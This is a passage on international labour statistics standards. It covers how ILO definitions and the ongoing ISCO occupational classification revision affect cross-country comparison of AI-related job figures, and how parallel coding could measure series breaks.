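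International standards provide only part of what such coordination would need. The 2013 resolution of the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, amended in 2023, defines who counts as employed or unemployed but does not classify job losses by cause. The ILO is also revising ISCO, its classification of occupations, which dates from 2008 and so predates many jobs that involve AI. New codes would describe current work better, but if countries adopted them in different years, the breaks in their occupational figures would fall at different times. Researchers could measure each break if the same survey answers were coded under both versions for a year or more, much as the Dutch measured theirs by running their old and new surveys side by side.
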